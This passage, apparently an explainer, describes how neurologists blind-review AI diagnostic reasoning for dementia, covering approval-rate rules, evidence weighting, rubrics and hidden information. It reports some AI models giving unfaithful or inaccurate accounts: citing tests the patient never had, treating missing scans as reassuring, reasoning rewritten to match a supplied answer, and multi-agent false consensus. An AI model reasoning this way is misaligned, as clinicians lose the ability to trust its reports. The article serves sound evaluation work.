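# Blind review of AI diagnostic reasoning by neurologists: how it works and what approval rates show

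## What is a neurologist asked to review, and what is an approval rate?

Some AI systems that diagnose neurological disease give a written account of their reasoning with each diagnosis. To find out whether these accounts would satisfy a specialist, developers ask neurologists to judge each one in a sample. They usually hide information that could sway the neurologists, such as which system wrote the account or what the patient's actual diagnosis was, which makes the review blind. The result is often reported as an approval rate, the share of reviewed accounts that the neurologists found acceptable.

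### How a neurologist reaches a diagnosis

Alzheimer's disease is a good first example because its diagnosis draws on many kinds of evidence. A neurologist who suspects it must determine how far the patient's thinking has declined and what is causing the decline. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Langenhove, Van Mossevelde and colleagues, 2026), a consensus statement by 31 Belgian experts, defines the terms for both. Dementia is a measurable decline in one or more thinking abilities that interferes with independence in everyday life. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a decline greater than age would explain that does not interfere with independence. Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, involves plaques of the protein amyloid-β and tangles of the protein tau in the brain. A patient can therefore have MCI caused by Alzheimer's disease,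 or dementia caused by something else.

The work-up starts with the patient's history, including an account from someone who knows the patient well, followed by a physical examination, cognitive tests, brain imaging and laboratory tests. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) helps distinguish between causes, and a shrunken hippocampus, which memory depends on, suggests Alzheimer's disease. If Alzheimer's is still suspected, the neurologist looks for its biomarkers, either amyloid and tau in cerebrospinal fluid (CSF) collected by lumbar puncture, or amyloid on a positron emission tomography (PET) scan. Blood tests are replacing some of these tests. The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) accepts them in place of PET or CSF tests if their sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%, but never in place of the clinical evaluation.

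The hard part is deciding how much each finding should count. According to figures compiled by Van Langenhove and colleagues, about a third of cognitively normal people test positive for amyloid by age 80. A 65-year-old man with positive amyloid biomarkers has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 12.9% for a man of the same age without them. Between half and three quarters of patients with dementia with Lewy bodies, a different disease, are also amyloid-positive. A positive amyloid test should therefore count for less in a very old patient, or in one whose main problem is not memory.

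### How an AI agent produces a reasoning trajectory

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, such as a patient database or a program that measures brain volumes on an MRI scan. *MedOrch* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to build such an agent. The model receives instructions that list the tools, with examples of how to call them. While it writes out its reasoning, it can insert a special marker that requests, for instance, an image analysis. The software detects the marker, sends the query to the right tool and puts the result back into the text. The model then continues writing, and the cycle repeats until it writes a conclusion without requesting another tool. The software logs every call and result.

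*AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to choose tools that suit the available data and another to check the tools' outputs and combine them, under diagnostic guidelines, into a report. If a patient has no genetic data, the system skips the tool that calculates genetic risk and uses the remaining data.

A reasoning trajectory is the written record of the agent's steps from patient data to diagnosis, including its tool calls and intermediate conclusions. He and colleagues had their agent work through the same case several times, and for one patient they describe two trajectories that reached different conclusions.

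| | Trajectory that began with CSF | Trajectory that began with MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | Queries the records for CSF measurements and cognitive scores | Measures brain volumes on the MRI scan |
| Middle steps | Calculates the ratio of tau to amyloid-β; consults guideline literature | Interprets the hippocampal volume with a literature search; cross-checks cognitive scales |
| Conclusion | Alzheimer's disease | Mild cognitive impairment, with follow-up |

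Each column could be the work of a competent doctor, but the agent had to choose one of three labels (normal, MCI or Alzheimer's disease), so at most one trajectory can have reached the correct label. The two answers are closer than they look. *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* (2026) points out that both main sets of diagnostic criteria count MCI with positive biomarkers as symptomatic Alzheimer's disease. In data sets of this kind, the label "Alzheimer's disease" generally means that the patient already has dementia, so the two conclusions differ mainly in whether the patient can still live independently. Neither a tau ratio nor a hippocampal volume can establish this, and a neurologist reading either trajectory would want to see how the agent determined it.

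The accuracy figures show how often such splits matter. With the better of two language models, the agent gave the right label on 88.71% of 638 questions in a single attempt, and on 89.93% when the label was chosen by a vote among five attempts. The study's headline figure, 93.26%, counts a question as correct if any of the five attempts was correct. A clinic cannot achieve that rate in practice, because a doctor who doesn't already know the answer can judge the five attempts only by their reasoning.

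The reasoning can also contain errors that someone scoring only the final label would miss. *AD-Reasoning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that writes its reasoning without calling tools. The patient is an 88-year-old woman with a shrunken hippocampus, a score of 20 out of 30 on a cognitive test, a normal amyloid scan and raised total tau. The model diagnoses MCI with medium confidence. Its two-sentence explanation reads like part of a hospital letter, but it cites a raised level of phosphorylated tau, when the printed patient data include only total tau. It also treats tau as a sign of Alzheimer's pathology "despite normal amyloid PET", although the disease involves both amyloid and tau.

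According to *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), most evaluations score only the final answer, a gap that expert review is meant to fill. There is little evidence on agents in neurology. In *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues (2026) found 36 eligible studies up to February 2026. Only three tested agents, and all 36 had a high risk of bias.

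### What reviewers receive

A reviewer is a physician who judges trajectories for a study. In a blind review, the organisers withhold certain facts from the reviewer. Studies differ in what they withhold, so each has to state it. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested systems on written neurological cases, and a neuromuscular specialist scored the outputs without access to the sealed key that matched them to systems. In *DepressionAgent* (2026), whose system assesses the risk of depression from video, five psychiatrists knew that they were reading a model's intermediate steps but did not know the true label of each case. This label is the reference diagnosis, which a study treats as correct when it scores a system's answer.

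A reference diagnosis often comes from other doctors. *"Real‐world" eligibility for anti‐amyloid treatment in a tertiary memory clinic setting* (2025) describes how patients at the Alzheimer Center Amsterdam see a neurologist and undergo cognitive testing, MRI, laboratory tests and CSF analysis, after which specialists from several disciplines meet to agree on a diagnosis. Hou and colleagues likewise treated the clinical diagnoses recorded in their six patient cohorts as correct. Such a diagnosis is a strong standard, but it is still a judgement and can be wrong.

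The review form determines what can be calculated from the results. *Dementia-R1* (2026) had experts compare two anonymised answers about the same patient and choose the better one, or a tie. This shows which answer they preferred, but the preferred answer may still be poor. Scores on a scale give an approval rate only after someone picks a cut-off. In *DepressionAgent*, for example, psychiatrists rated the coherence of the reasoning from one to five. 68.0% of the ratings fell in the study's top band and 82.0% reached at least the middle of the scale, so either figure could be reported as the approval rate for coherence.

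### How the rule changes the rate

Even when verdicts are yes or no, reviewers can disagree about a trajectory, so the study needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one number. In an invented example, three reviewers, A, B and C, each judge the same ten trajectories.

| Trajectory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 8 |
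| Reviewer B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | 7 |
| Reviewer C | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | 6 |
| Yes votes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 21 |

- Counting single verdicts, 21 of 30 are approvals, so the rate is 70%.
- By majority, a trajectory passes with at least two yes votes. Eight of ten do, which makes 80%.
- By unanimity, it needs all three. Four of ten have them, and the rate drops to 40%.

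The 40% and 80% rates come from the same trajectories and the same reviewers. The unanimous rate can never exceed the majority rate or the single-verdict rate. The majority rate can be higher or lower than the single-verdict rate, but it tends to be higher when reviewers approve most of what they see. If three reviewers each approve 70% of trajectories at random, without reading them, the chance that at least two approve a given trajectory is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%. With five such reviewers, the chance of at least three approvals is about 84%. So a majority rate of around 80% is possible even if the verdicts have no connection to the text, and adding reviewers can raise the rate without any improvement in the reasoning.

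*DepressionAgent* reports that the system's judgements about conflicts between speech and behaviour were reasonable in nine of ten cases (90.0%), and that its reassessments of cases it had first rated low-risk were reasonable in eleven of twelve (91.7%). A step counted as reasonable if at least half of the five psychiatrists called it reasonable, but individual psychiatrists often disagreed. The study describes these rates as "descriptive evidence of perceived plausibility" and does not claim clinical validity.

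The choice of rule can matter just as much with two reviewers. In *MamaReason* (2026), a study of unfinished reasoning in clinical language models, two clinicians checked 35 cases for a list of faults. Both flagged one particular fault in seven cases, at least one clinician flagged it in 20, and neither did in 15. If the fault counts only when both clinicians flag it, 28 of the 35 cases (80%) are free of it, compared with 15 (43%) if one clinician is enough. The sample deliberately included many failures, so neither percentage describes the model's ordinary output, but the difference between them comes entirely from the rule.

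### Four questions that one number can seem to answer

When neurologists approve 90% of a system's trajectories, readers may interpret the result in several ways, and it helps to consider each one separately.

**Is the text coherent?** Reasoning is coherent if its steps fit together and lead to the conclusion, which a program can partly check. Chen and colleagues trained their model with a reward for coherence, using another model to score how well the reasoning supported the diagnosis, at 0, 0.5 or 1. When developers train a model for coherence, coherent output is weak evidence of anything more. A coherent argument can also start from a false premise. For example, one error the psychiatrists found in *DepressionAgent* was that the system had mistaken the lyrics of background music for the speaker's own words.

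An approval rate measures how often experts accept a model's output, for a given set of reviewers, cases and acceptance rule. Reviewers can accept an output and still have serious reservations. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), two paediatric neurologists read a model's reasoning and accepted or rejected its output. They often agreed that a prediction was clinically plausible but pointed out a recurring gap, such as a missed seizure classification or an unsafe combination of drugs.

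A reviewer who sees only the finished explanation has no direct way to tell whether it describes how the system reached its diagnosis. For some of the training examples behind *AD-Reasoning*, the model that wrote them kept reaching the wrong diagnosis. The developers' procedure then gave it the right one and told it to correct its reasoning to match, so the reasoning in those examples did not produce the diagnosis it supports. An explanation can also misstate the evidence. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) records an AI report that treated missing MRI, PET and CSF results as reassuring findings.

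Accuracy is measured by comparing each diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, regardless of what reviewers think of the reasoning. Hou and colleagues measured 84.9% accuracy over 10,303 cases, which leaves roughly 1,550 wrong. An approval rate cannot replace this comparison. A neurologist could reasonably approve both of the trajectories that He and colleagues describe. The approval rate would then be 100%, even though at least one of the two diagnoses does not match the reference. A neurologist who rejects a trajectory because it cites a test the patient never had may also be rejecting a correct diagnosis.

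## What should the reviewers rate?

If the only question on a review form is whether the reasoning is acceptable, each neurologist has to decide what "acceptable" means, and two reviewers who notice the same fault may give opposite verdicts. This is less likely if the form names the faults. Most of the faults that matter in a diagnosis fall under two criteria, logical consistency and weighting rationality. Logical consistency means that the steps do not contradict each other or the patient data, and that the conclusion follows from them. Weighting rationality means that each finding affects the conclusion as much as its diagnostic value warrants.

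### Logical consistency

It helps to split this criterion into four faults, because reviewers detect each of them in a different way. The examples are invented.

| Fault | What the reviewer looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with the data | A statement that conflicts with the patient's record | The record puts the hippocampal volume in the lowest 2% for the patient's age, and the agent calls it normal |
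| Contradiction between steps | Two statements that cannot both be true | The agent first writes that the patient manages her own finances, then counts her inability to do so as evidence of dementia |
| Unsupported step | A statement about the patient with no basis in the record or in earlier steps | The agent cites fluctuating alertness, which the record never mentions |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Steps that could all be true while the conclusion remains unjustified | Every step describes memory loss in a patient who lives independently, and the agent concludes that she has dementia |

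Reviewers also need instructions for borderline cases. A step contradicts the data if it misreports a test that the patient had, and it is unsupported if it cites a test that the patient never had. For example, the model that Chen and colleagues trained cited phosphorylated tau for a woman whose data included only total tau. General medical knowledge needs no support in the record, so "a shrunken hippocampus suggests Alzheimer's disease" is not an unsupported step.

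A single error can also spread to later steps. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied systems in which several language-model agents take on clinical roles, discuss a case and settle on an answer. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later agents built on the mistaken description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. Reviewers would record many faults if they marked every step this mistake affected, but only one if they marked just its first appearance. Either method can work if all reviewers use the same one, but marking the first appearance shows where the reasoning went wrong.

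Reviewers can agree on some of these faults more easily than others. Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts judge 40 instances for each of ten faults, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for misread input, 0.62 for conflicts that the agents left unresolved in discussion, and 0.41 for contradictions that the system ignored when it combined the agents' views. Forty instances give rough estimates, but the order makes sense. A reviewer can check for a misread scan by looking at the scan. In one of the ignored contradictions, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their views treated this as a difference in terminology. Only someone who knows the staging rules would notice. It may help to have reviewers copy out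 the two conflicting passages so that others can check the claim.

### How much each finding should count

A trajectory can be free of all four faults and still rest on the wrong evidence. Probability theory offers a standard for how much each finding should count. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients with the alternative. A ratio above 1 supports the disease, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. The ratios act on the odds of the disease, which are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

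posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds of the disease before the findings, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. The formula holds if the findings are independent given the diagnosis, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help predict another, either among patients who have the disease or among those who don't.

A hypothetical patient with memory complaints visits a clinic where half of such patients have Alzheimer's disease, so the prior odds are 1. The patient has a positive blood biomarker and a shrunken hippocampus on MRI, but also early hallucinations, which count against Alzheimer's.

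| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this finding | Contribution (log₂ of the ratio) | Share of all contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood biomarker | 6 | 6 | +2.58 | 56% |
| Hippocampal atrophy | 2 | 12 | +1.00 | 22% |
| Early hallucinations | 0.5 | 6 | −1.00 | 22% |

The final odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 6/7, or 86%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the contributions comparable. In base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds. The atrophy doubles the odds and the hallucinations halve them, so they cancel out and the diagnosis depends on the blood test.

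Suppose that a system diagnoses Alzheimer's disease in this patient and attributes 60% of its decision to the MRI. The evidence favours that diagnosis, but the weighting is wrong. The MRI's share of all contributions is 22%, or 28% if only the two supporting findings count. To reach 60% of all contributions, the atrophy would need a likelihood ratio of about 42 instead of 2.

The error does no harm here, but it could in the next patient. Suppose that patient has the same atrophy and hallucinations, but a negative blood test with a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The correct odds are 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, a probability of 17%. If the system uses a ratio of 42 instead of 2 for the atrophy, the odds come to 4.2, and it would report Alzheimer's disease with 81% confidence. A reviewer who checks the weighting could catch the error in the first patient's case, before it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

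A likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative diagnosis. The ratio of 6 in the example compares Alzheimer's disease with all other causes combined. Hallucinations early in the illness suggest dementia with Lewy bodies, and Van Langenhove and colleagues report that between half and three quarters of patients with that disease are amyloid-positive. Even if every patient with Alzheimer's disease tested positive for amyloid, the ratio for Alzheimer's over dementia with Lewy bodies after a positive result would be at most 2, and perhaps only 1.3. Two neurologists with different alternatives in mind could therefore disagree about the weight of the same test and both be right. Reviewers should judge each finding against the main competing diagnosis and write down which one they used.

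### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula gives the wrong probability when findings overlap. Suppose the laboratory measures a second marker in the same blood sample, and this marker also has a likelihood ratio of 6 on its own. Multiplying the two ratios gives 36 and, with the other findings unchanged, a probability of 97%. But if the second marker is positive whenever the first one is, it adds no information, and the probability is still 86%. The correct calculation multiplies the first marker's ratio by the second marker's ratio among patients who already tested positive for the first. If that ratio were 1.5, the odds would be 9 to 1 and the probability 90%.

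An agent with many tools can easily count the same evidence more than once. One tool measures the volume of the hippocampus, another grades the shrinkage of the surrounding temporal lobe, and a third retrieves the radiologist's report. The trajectory then seems to contain three findings in favour of Alzheimer's disease, all from one scan. Reviewers can guard against this by grouping findings that measure the same thing and weighing each group as a whole.

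Opinions can also overlap. Zhu and colleagues report that in 98.42% of cases, the agents at some point repeated earlier views instead of re-examining the evidence. If a second agent restates the first one's conclusion, its opinion has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it sounds independent.

### What a reviewer can realistically judge

No neurologist knows the likelihood ratio of every finding, and published values vary with the patients studied, so a rough scale is more practical. For each important finding, the reviewer notes whether it supports the diagnosis strongly or weakly, counts against it strongly or weakly, or does neither. The reviewer then compares this rating with the weight the agent gives the finding in the trajectory. It is a fault if the agent counts a finding in the wrong direction, or treats it as strong when the reviewer considers it weak, or the reverse. Omitting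 an important finding is also a fault, since it amounts to giving the finding no weight.

Medical education already tests how students judge findings one at a time. *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* describes the Clinical Data Interpretation test, in which students read a patient's main complaint and one further piece of clinical data, then say how likely a given diagnosis is. The test has 72 such questions, each with a single correct answer. A study could prepare a similar answer key for its main findings before the review begins and use it to settle disagreements. Some reviews of AI reasoning already include a related item, such as "misweighted findings" in *MamaReason*.

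### Weights for a whole task and weights for one patient

Some systems have explicit weights, which seems to make the reviewer's job easier. Shen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Dementia-Agents*, describe a system with five expert models. One covers risk factors, one the results of cognitive tests, one the caregiver's reports, one the patient's speech and one the patient's drawings and handwriting. Each expert produces a probability for every possible diagnosis. A coordinator then takes a weighted average:

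p = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α₅p₅

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1. The developers chose the values that worked best on a set of patients kept aside for this purpose. Cognitive tests received the most weight for deciding the stage (healthy, MCI or dementia), and caregivers' reports received the most for deciding the type of dementia. Shen and colleagues write that an independent review by clinicians found these weights consistent with routine diagnosis, but they do not say how many clinicians took part, what criteria they used or whether the review was blind.

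This finding concerns the task as a whole. The weights are the same for every patient, but the value of a piece of evidence varies from patient to patient. A low score on a language-based test means less if the patient barely speaks the language, and a caregiver's report means less if the caregiver sees the patient only twice a year. A clinician can find the weights sensible in general and still object to how they apply to a particular patient.

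A weighted average also differs from the likelihood-ratio standard. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each independently arrives at an 80% probability of dementia. Their average is 80%, but the formula above multiplies their two likelihood ratios of 4 to give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. The average can never exceed the highest individual probability, so it gives too little weight to agreement between independent sources.

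It is also unclear how much the learned weights matter. On the 103 test patients, the system identified the stage correctly in 75.7% of cases with the learned weights and 73.8% with equal weights, a difference of two patients. Removing the cognitive expert lowered accuracy to 70.9%, so the results support using cognitive tests more strongly than giving them any particular weight.

### Credit for a role instead of a reason

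Systems with several agents are prone to another weighting fault, which Zhu and colleagues call authority bias. The part of the system that makes the final decision accepts a claim because of which agent made it, without checking the claim against the case. In one example, agents disagreed about a CT scan of the pelvis. Two specialist agents held to one answer, but the system adopted the other because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology".

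Human doctors have good reason to trust a radiologist about a scan, because radiologists have years of training that their colleagues lack. In the systems Zhu and colleagues tested, all the agents in a run used the same language model, and the "radiologist" label was only part of an agent's instructions and gave it no additional skill. Measured performance can justify trust in a source, as with a validated program for measuring brain volumes, but a role name alone does not.

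An automated auditor found authority bias in 28.76% of 14,400 cases, which were drawn from sets of medical questions, not from a neurology clinic. The true rate is probably lower, because experts confirmed only 13 of the 20 positive findings they checked and found no missed instances among 20 negative ones. If those proportions held across all the cases, the rate would be about 19%. The experts agreed only moderately with one another on this fault, with a kappa of 0.48.

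Reviewers should therefore mark agreement with a specialist agent as a fault only when the trajectory gives the agent's role as the reason and cites no measurement or image finding. An example is "the neuroradiology agent favours Alzheimer's disease, so this is the most likely diagnosis".

### Rubrics in use

Several published scoring rubrics break reasoning into parts. *From Answers to Arguments* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to diagnosis. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) divides the care of patients with kidney disease into nine steps. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives seven dimensions from interviews with 11 physicians. Another rubric, the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) score, has four parts, according to *Conditional Perplexity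 Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*.

| Rubric | What reviewers score | Scale | Part closest to weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulmin (Zhan and colleagues) | Facts; link from facts to diagnosis; medical knowledge behind the link; alternatives; stated certainty; final diagnosis | 1 to 5 each | Link from facts to diagnosis |
| Nephrology (Yano and colleagues) | Summary; possible diagnoses; further questions and examinations; test plan; interpretation of results; updated diagnosis; treatment; monitoring; plan if the patient gets worse | 0 to 2 each | Updated diagnosis |
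| R-IDEA | Summary; possible diagnoses; explanation of the leading diagnosis; justification of the alternatives | 10 points in total | Explanation of the leading diagnosis |
| Seven dimensions (Xu and colleagues) | Logic of the questioning; accuracy and completeness of the diagnosis; soundness of the reasoning; suitability and completeness of the treatment; overall acceptability | 1 to 5 each | Soundness of the reasoning |

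All four cover some aspect of consistency, but none has a separate item for whether each finding received the right weight. The system that credited the MRI with 60% could do well on the Toulmin rubric because it reported the facts correctly, hippocampal atrophy does suggest Alzheimer's disease, and a paragraph ruling out other causes would earn points for alternatives. A reviewer might lower the score for the link between facts and diagnosis, but the rubric's wording wouldn't prompt them to. Researchers who want to report on weighting have to add an item for it.

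### Scores for each step or one overall verdict

Scoring each step shows where a system is weak. Four nephrologists used the rubric of Yano and colleagues to score four language models on nine cases, without knowing which model had written what. Across the models, scores were lowest for listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment, and highest for summarising the case and updating the diagnosis. A developer can act on this pattern, which a single verdict would have hidden.

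Rating nine steps in nine cases for four models required 324 scores from each nephrologist. Their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation of 0.36 for the averaged scores, where 1 means that the reviewers' scores match. The published averages are also hard to interpret because they lie between 6 and 8, although the scale for each step ends at 2. Adding up the four reviewers' scores would give a maximum of 8, but the study reports one average of 8.00 with a standard deviation of 0.87, which is impossible if no score can exceed 8. How the steps rank is therefore more informative than their scores.

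An overall verdict is quicker and can capture faults that the rubric's designers did not foresee, but it also reflects things other than the reasoning. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 37 physicians scored written case analyses by language models and doctors on the seven dimensions and also ranked them. An extra point for overall acceptability, which included whether the advice was feasible and showed awareness of risk, was associated with a bigger improvement in rank than an extra point for sound reasoning (coefficients of 0.58 and 0.33). A neurologist who gives only an overall verdict may also be judging the usefulness of the advice more than the reasoning behind it.

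For an approval rate, a reasonable compromise is to have reviewers mark specific faults first and then give an overall verdict. The marked faults explain the verdict, and a verdict of "not acceptable" with no fault marked suggests that the form lacks an item for the reviewer's objection. In neurology, the specialist in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* also scored each output on five separate dimensions.

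### Pass or fail, grades and a veto

A yes-or-no verdict directly gives an approval rate, but it treats a trajectory with one careless phrase the same as one that would mislead any reader. Grades preserve the difference but need a cut-off, which is best set before the review, in the written description of each grade. *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE*, on a practical examination for medical students, describes a scale built this way. A score of 2 means the student clearly met the minimum standard and passes, while scores of 1 (borderline) and 0 (substandard) are both fails.

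Yano and colleagues gave the same three numbers different meanings. Their middle grade is "reasonable but suboptimal", which many readers would consider a pass. Two studies could therefore have identical scores and very different approval rates.

The description of each grade should also cover only one thing. On Xu and colleagues' scale for diagnostic accuracy, the lowest grade describes a severe misdiagnosis that would have serious consequences, and the middle grade describes an inaccurate diagnosis that points in the right direction. Reviewers may not know how to grade a diagnosis that is completely wrong but harmless.

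Averaging scores can also hide a dangerous error. Zhan and colleagues convert the five reasoning scores of the Toulmin rubric to a scale from 0 to 100 and average them. If an agent misreads a normal amyloid scan as positive and builds an otherwise perfect argument on it, it could get the lowest mark for facts and the highest for everything else. Its average would be 80, which is higher than the 71.0 that the study's best model averaged when clinicians scored it.

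A veto avoids this by ruling out approval for any critical error, whatever the other scores. A critical error is a fault in reasoning that could lead to harm if a clinician acted on it. Physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues noticed such errors. One objected to a model's recommendation of large volumes of fluid for a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure, because the heart could not have coped. In a memory clinic, a comparable error would be to recommend an anti-amyloid drug while overlooking many small bleeds on the patient's MRI, because these drugs can cause bleeding in the brain.

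The study then has to decide how many reviewers it takes to veto a trajectory. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently notices a real critical error 60% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of sound trajectories as having one.

| Rule | Trajectories with a critical error that the veto stops | Sound trajectories that the veto stops |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is enough | 94% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 65% | under 1% |

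If missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, one reviewer should be enough to flag one. False alarms become less common if the reviewer has to name the error and the harm it could cause, and another neurologist can then check the claim.

### Can reviewers separate good reasoning from a correct diagnosis?

All these instructions assume that reviewers can judge the reasoning separately from the answer. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between physicians' scores for the accuracy of the diagnosis and for the soundness of the reasoning. The square of this is 0.58, so the two scores share a little over half of their variation. The researchers kept both, arguing that one concerns the outcome and the other the logic.

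The correlation between the two scores has at least three possible explanations. Sound reasoning may lead to correct diagnoses more often. Some physicians may be more generous than others on every dimension. Or physicians may have let the answer influence their view of the reasoning, which would have been easy because the screen showed the reference answers next to each analysis. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the study does not make clear whether it comes from the 37 physicians in the main evaluation or from an earlier phase.

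Remarks by the physicians suggest that the correctness of the diagnosis mattered to them. One said that "if the diagnosis is wrong, even the clearest inquiry logic won't help". But they could also judge the reasoning separately from the diagnosis. In a rare neurological case that most of the doctors and models got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct diagnosis, but the study describes its reasoning as incoherent and unable to support that diagnosis with evidence.

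The Toulmin study supports the same conclusion. Three clinicians scored the reasoning and the diagnoses of four versions of a language model on 50 cases. From the worst version to the best, the average reasoning score rose from 51.5 to 71.0, while the diagnosis score rose only from 46.7 to 53.3, so the clinicians were evidently not just copying one score into the other. Part of the gain may come from the training method, however, because the developers had used an automated version of the clinicians' rubric to select the best model's training examples.

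A review form can help reviewers separate the reasoning from the diagnosis by splitting the final judgement into two questions. Would the conclusion follow if every statement about the patient were true? Would the reviewer make the same diagnosis from the patient's record? If only the first answer is yes, the trajectory may be well argued from a false premise. If only the second is yes, the trajectory has reached a plausible diagnosis without justifying it.

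## What should be hidden from the reviewers?

A form that separates the reasoning from the diagnosis works best if the reviewer doesn't know which diagnosis is correct. The correct diagnosis is one of six facts that the organisers of a review can withhold. Withholding each one prevents a bias but has a drawback.

| Hidden fact | Bias this prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a human or an AI wrote the text | Marking the text up or down because of its author | The study needs human-written text in the same format |
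| Which system or version wrote it | Favouring the newer system, or one's own | The organisers have to remove traces of the system from the text |
| The reference diagnosis | Judging the reasoning by whether the answer is right | Reviewers may approve a persuasive wrong answer |
| The system's confidence, or a program's score | Following the number instead of the text | Reviewers cannot judge whether the confidence was justified |
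| Other reviewers' verdicts | Copying a colleague | Misunderstandings of the form come to light late |
| How the organisers chose the cases | Expecting many faults, or few | Anyone who helped prepare the cases should not review them |

### Who or what wrote the text

Some physicians trust advice less when they think an AI system produced it. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice, all written by human experts but some of it labeled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that the label hardly affected ratings of quality. One possible reason is that the earlier study included wrong advice, and people may forgive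 an AI system's errors less readily than a colleague's. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment with 1,050 people, who rated advice as slightly more reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) when its label named a human author.

Hiding the author makes sense when a study compares AI systems with doctors. But many reviews include only AI trajectories, and a list of tool calls would reveal their origin anyway. These reviewers know they are judging an AI system, but the organisers can still hide which system or version produced each trajectory. This helps because a neurologist who worked on the new version may want it to do well. Hiding the version takes little more than random labels and a sealed key, like the one in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*.

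### The reference diagnosis

The clearest evidence that knowing a case's outcome changes a reviewer's judgement comes from anaesthesia. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed, some temporarily and others permanently. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the original and altered versions into two sets and gave them to the reviewers, who did not know the study's purpose. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

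In 15 of the 21 pairs (71%), reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent, even though the care was the same. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

Caplan and colleagues studied care and injuries, whereas a neurologist reviewing a trajectory judges reasoning and a diagnosis. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied a closer situation, in which participants rated the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles. They rated it higher when the result was good, even though they knew everything the decision maker had known. Those who were asked felt that they should not consider the outcome, but they did so anyway. Telling neurologists to ignore the reference diagnosis is therefore unlikely to be enough.

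Knowing the answer can also change how a reviewer interprets the evidence. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, notes that radiologists who know a patient's outcome read chest X-rays differently from those who don't. It recommends withholding the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes.

A wrong diagnosis is some evidence of faulty reasoning, but sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. The hypothetical patient with a positive blood test, a shrunken hippocampus and early hallucinations had an 86% probability of Alzheimer's disease, so about one in seven such patients has something else. A neurologist who knows that this patient was one of the exceptions may reject a trajectory in which the AI weighed every finding correctly.

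Readers cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether this has happened. In a hypothetical example, a system diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and reviewers judge all 100 trajectories either with or without the reference diagnosis.

| | Approved, of 80 with a correct diagnosis | Approved, of 20 with a wrong diagnosis | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers don't know the reference diagnosis | 68 | 12 | 80% |
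| Reviewers know it | 76 | 4 | 80% |

The rates are equal, but the informed reviewers have mostly repeated the accuracy figure, which the developers could have calculated without them. Published studies differ on whether they hide the answer. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) included the true diagnosis in the material prepared for physicians, and the paediatric neurologists in the epilepsy study could see what the treating physician had chosen. Approval rates from such reviews are not comparable with those from reviews that hide the answer.

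### The case for telling reviewers the answer

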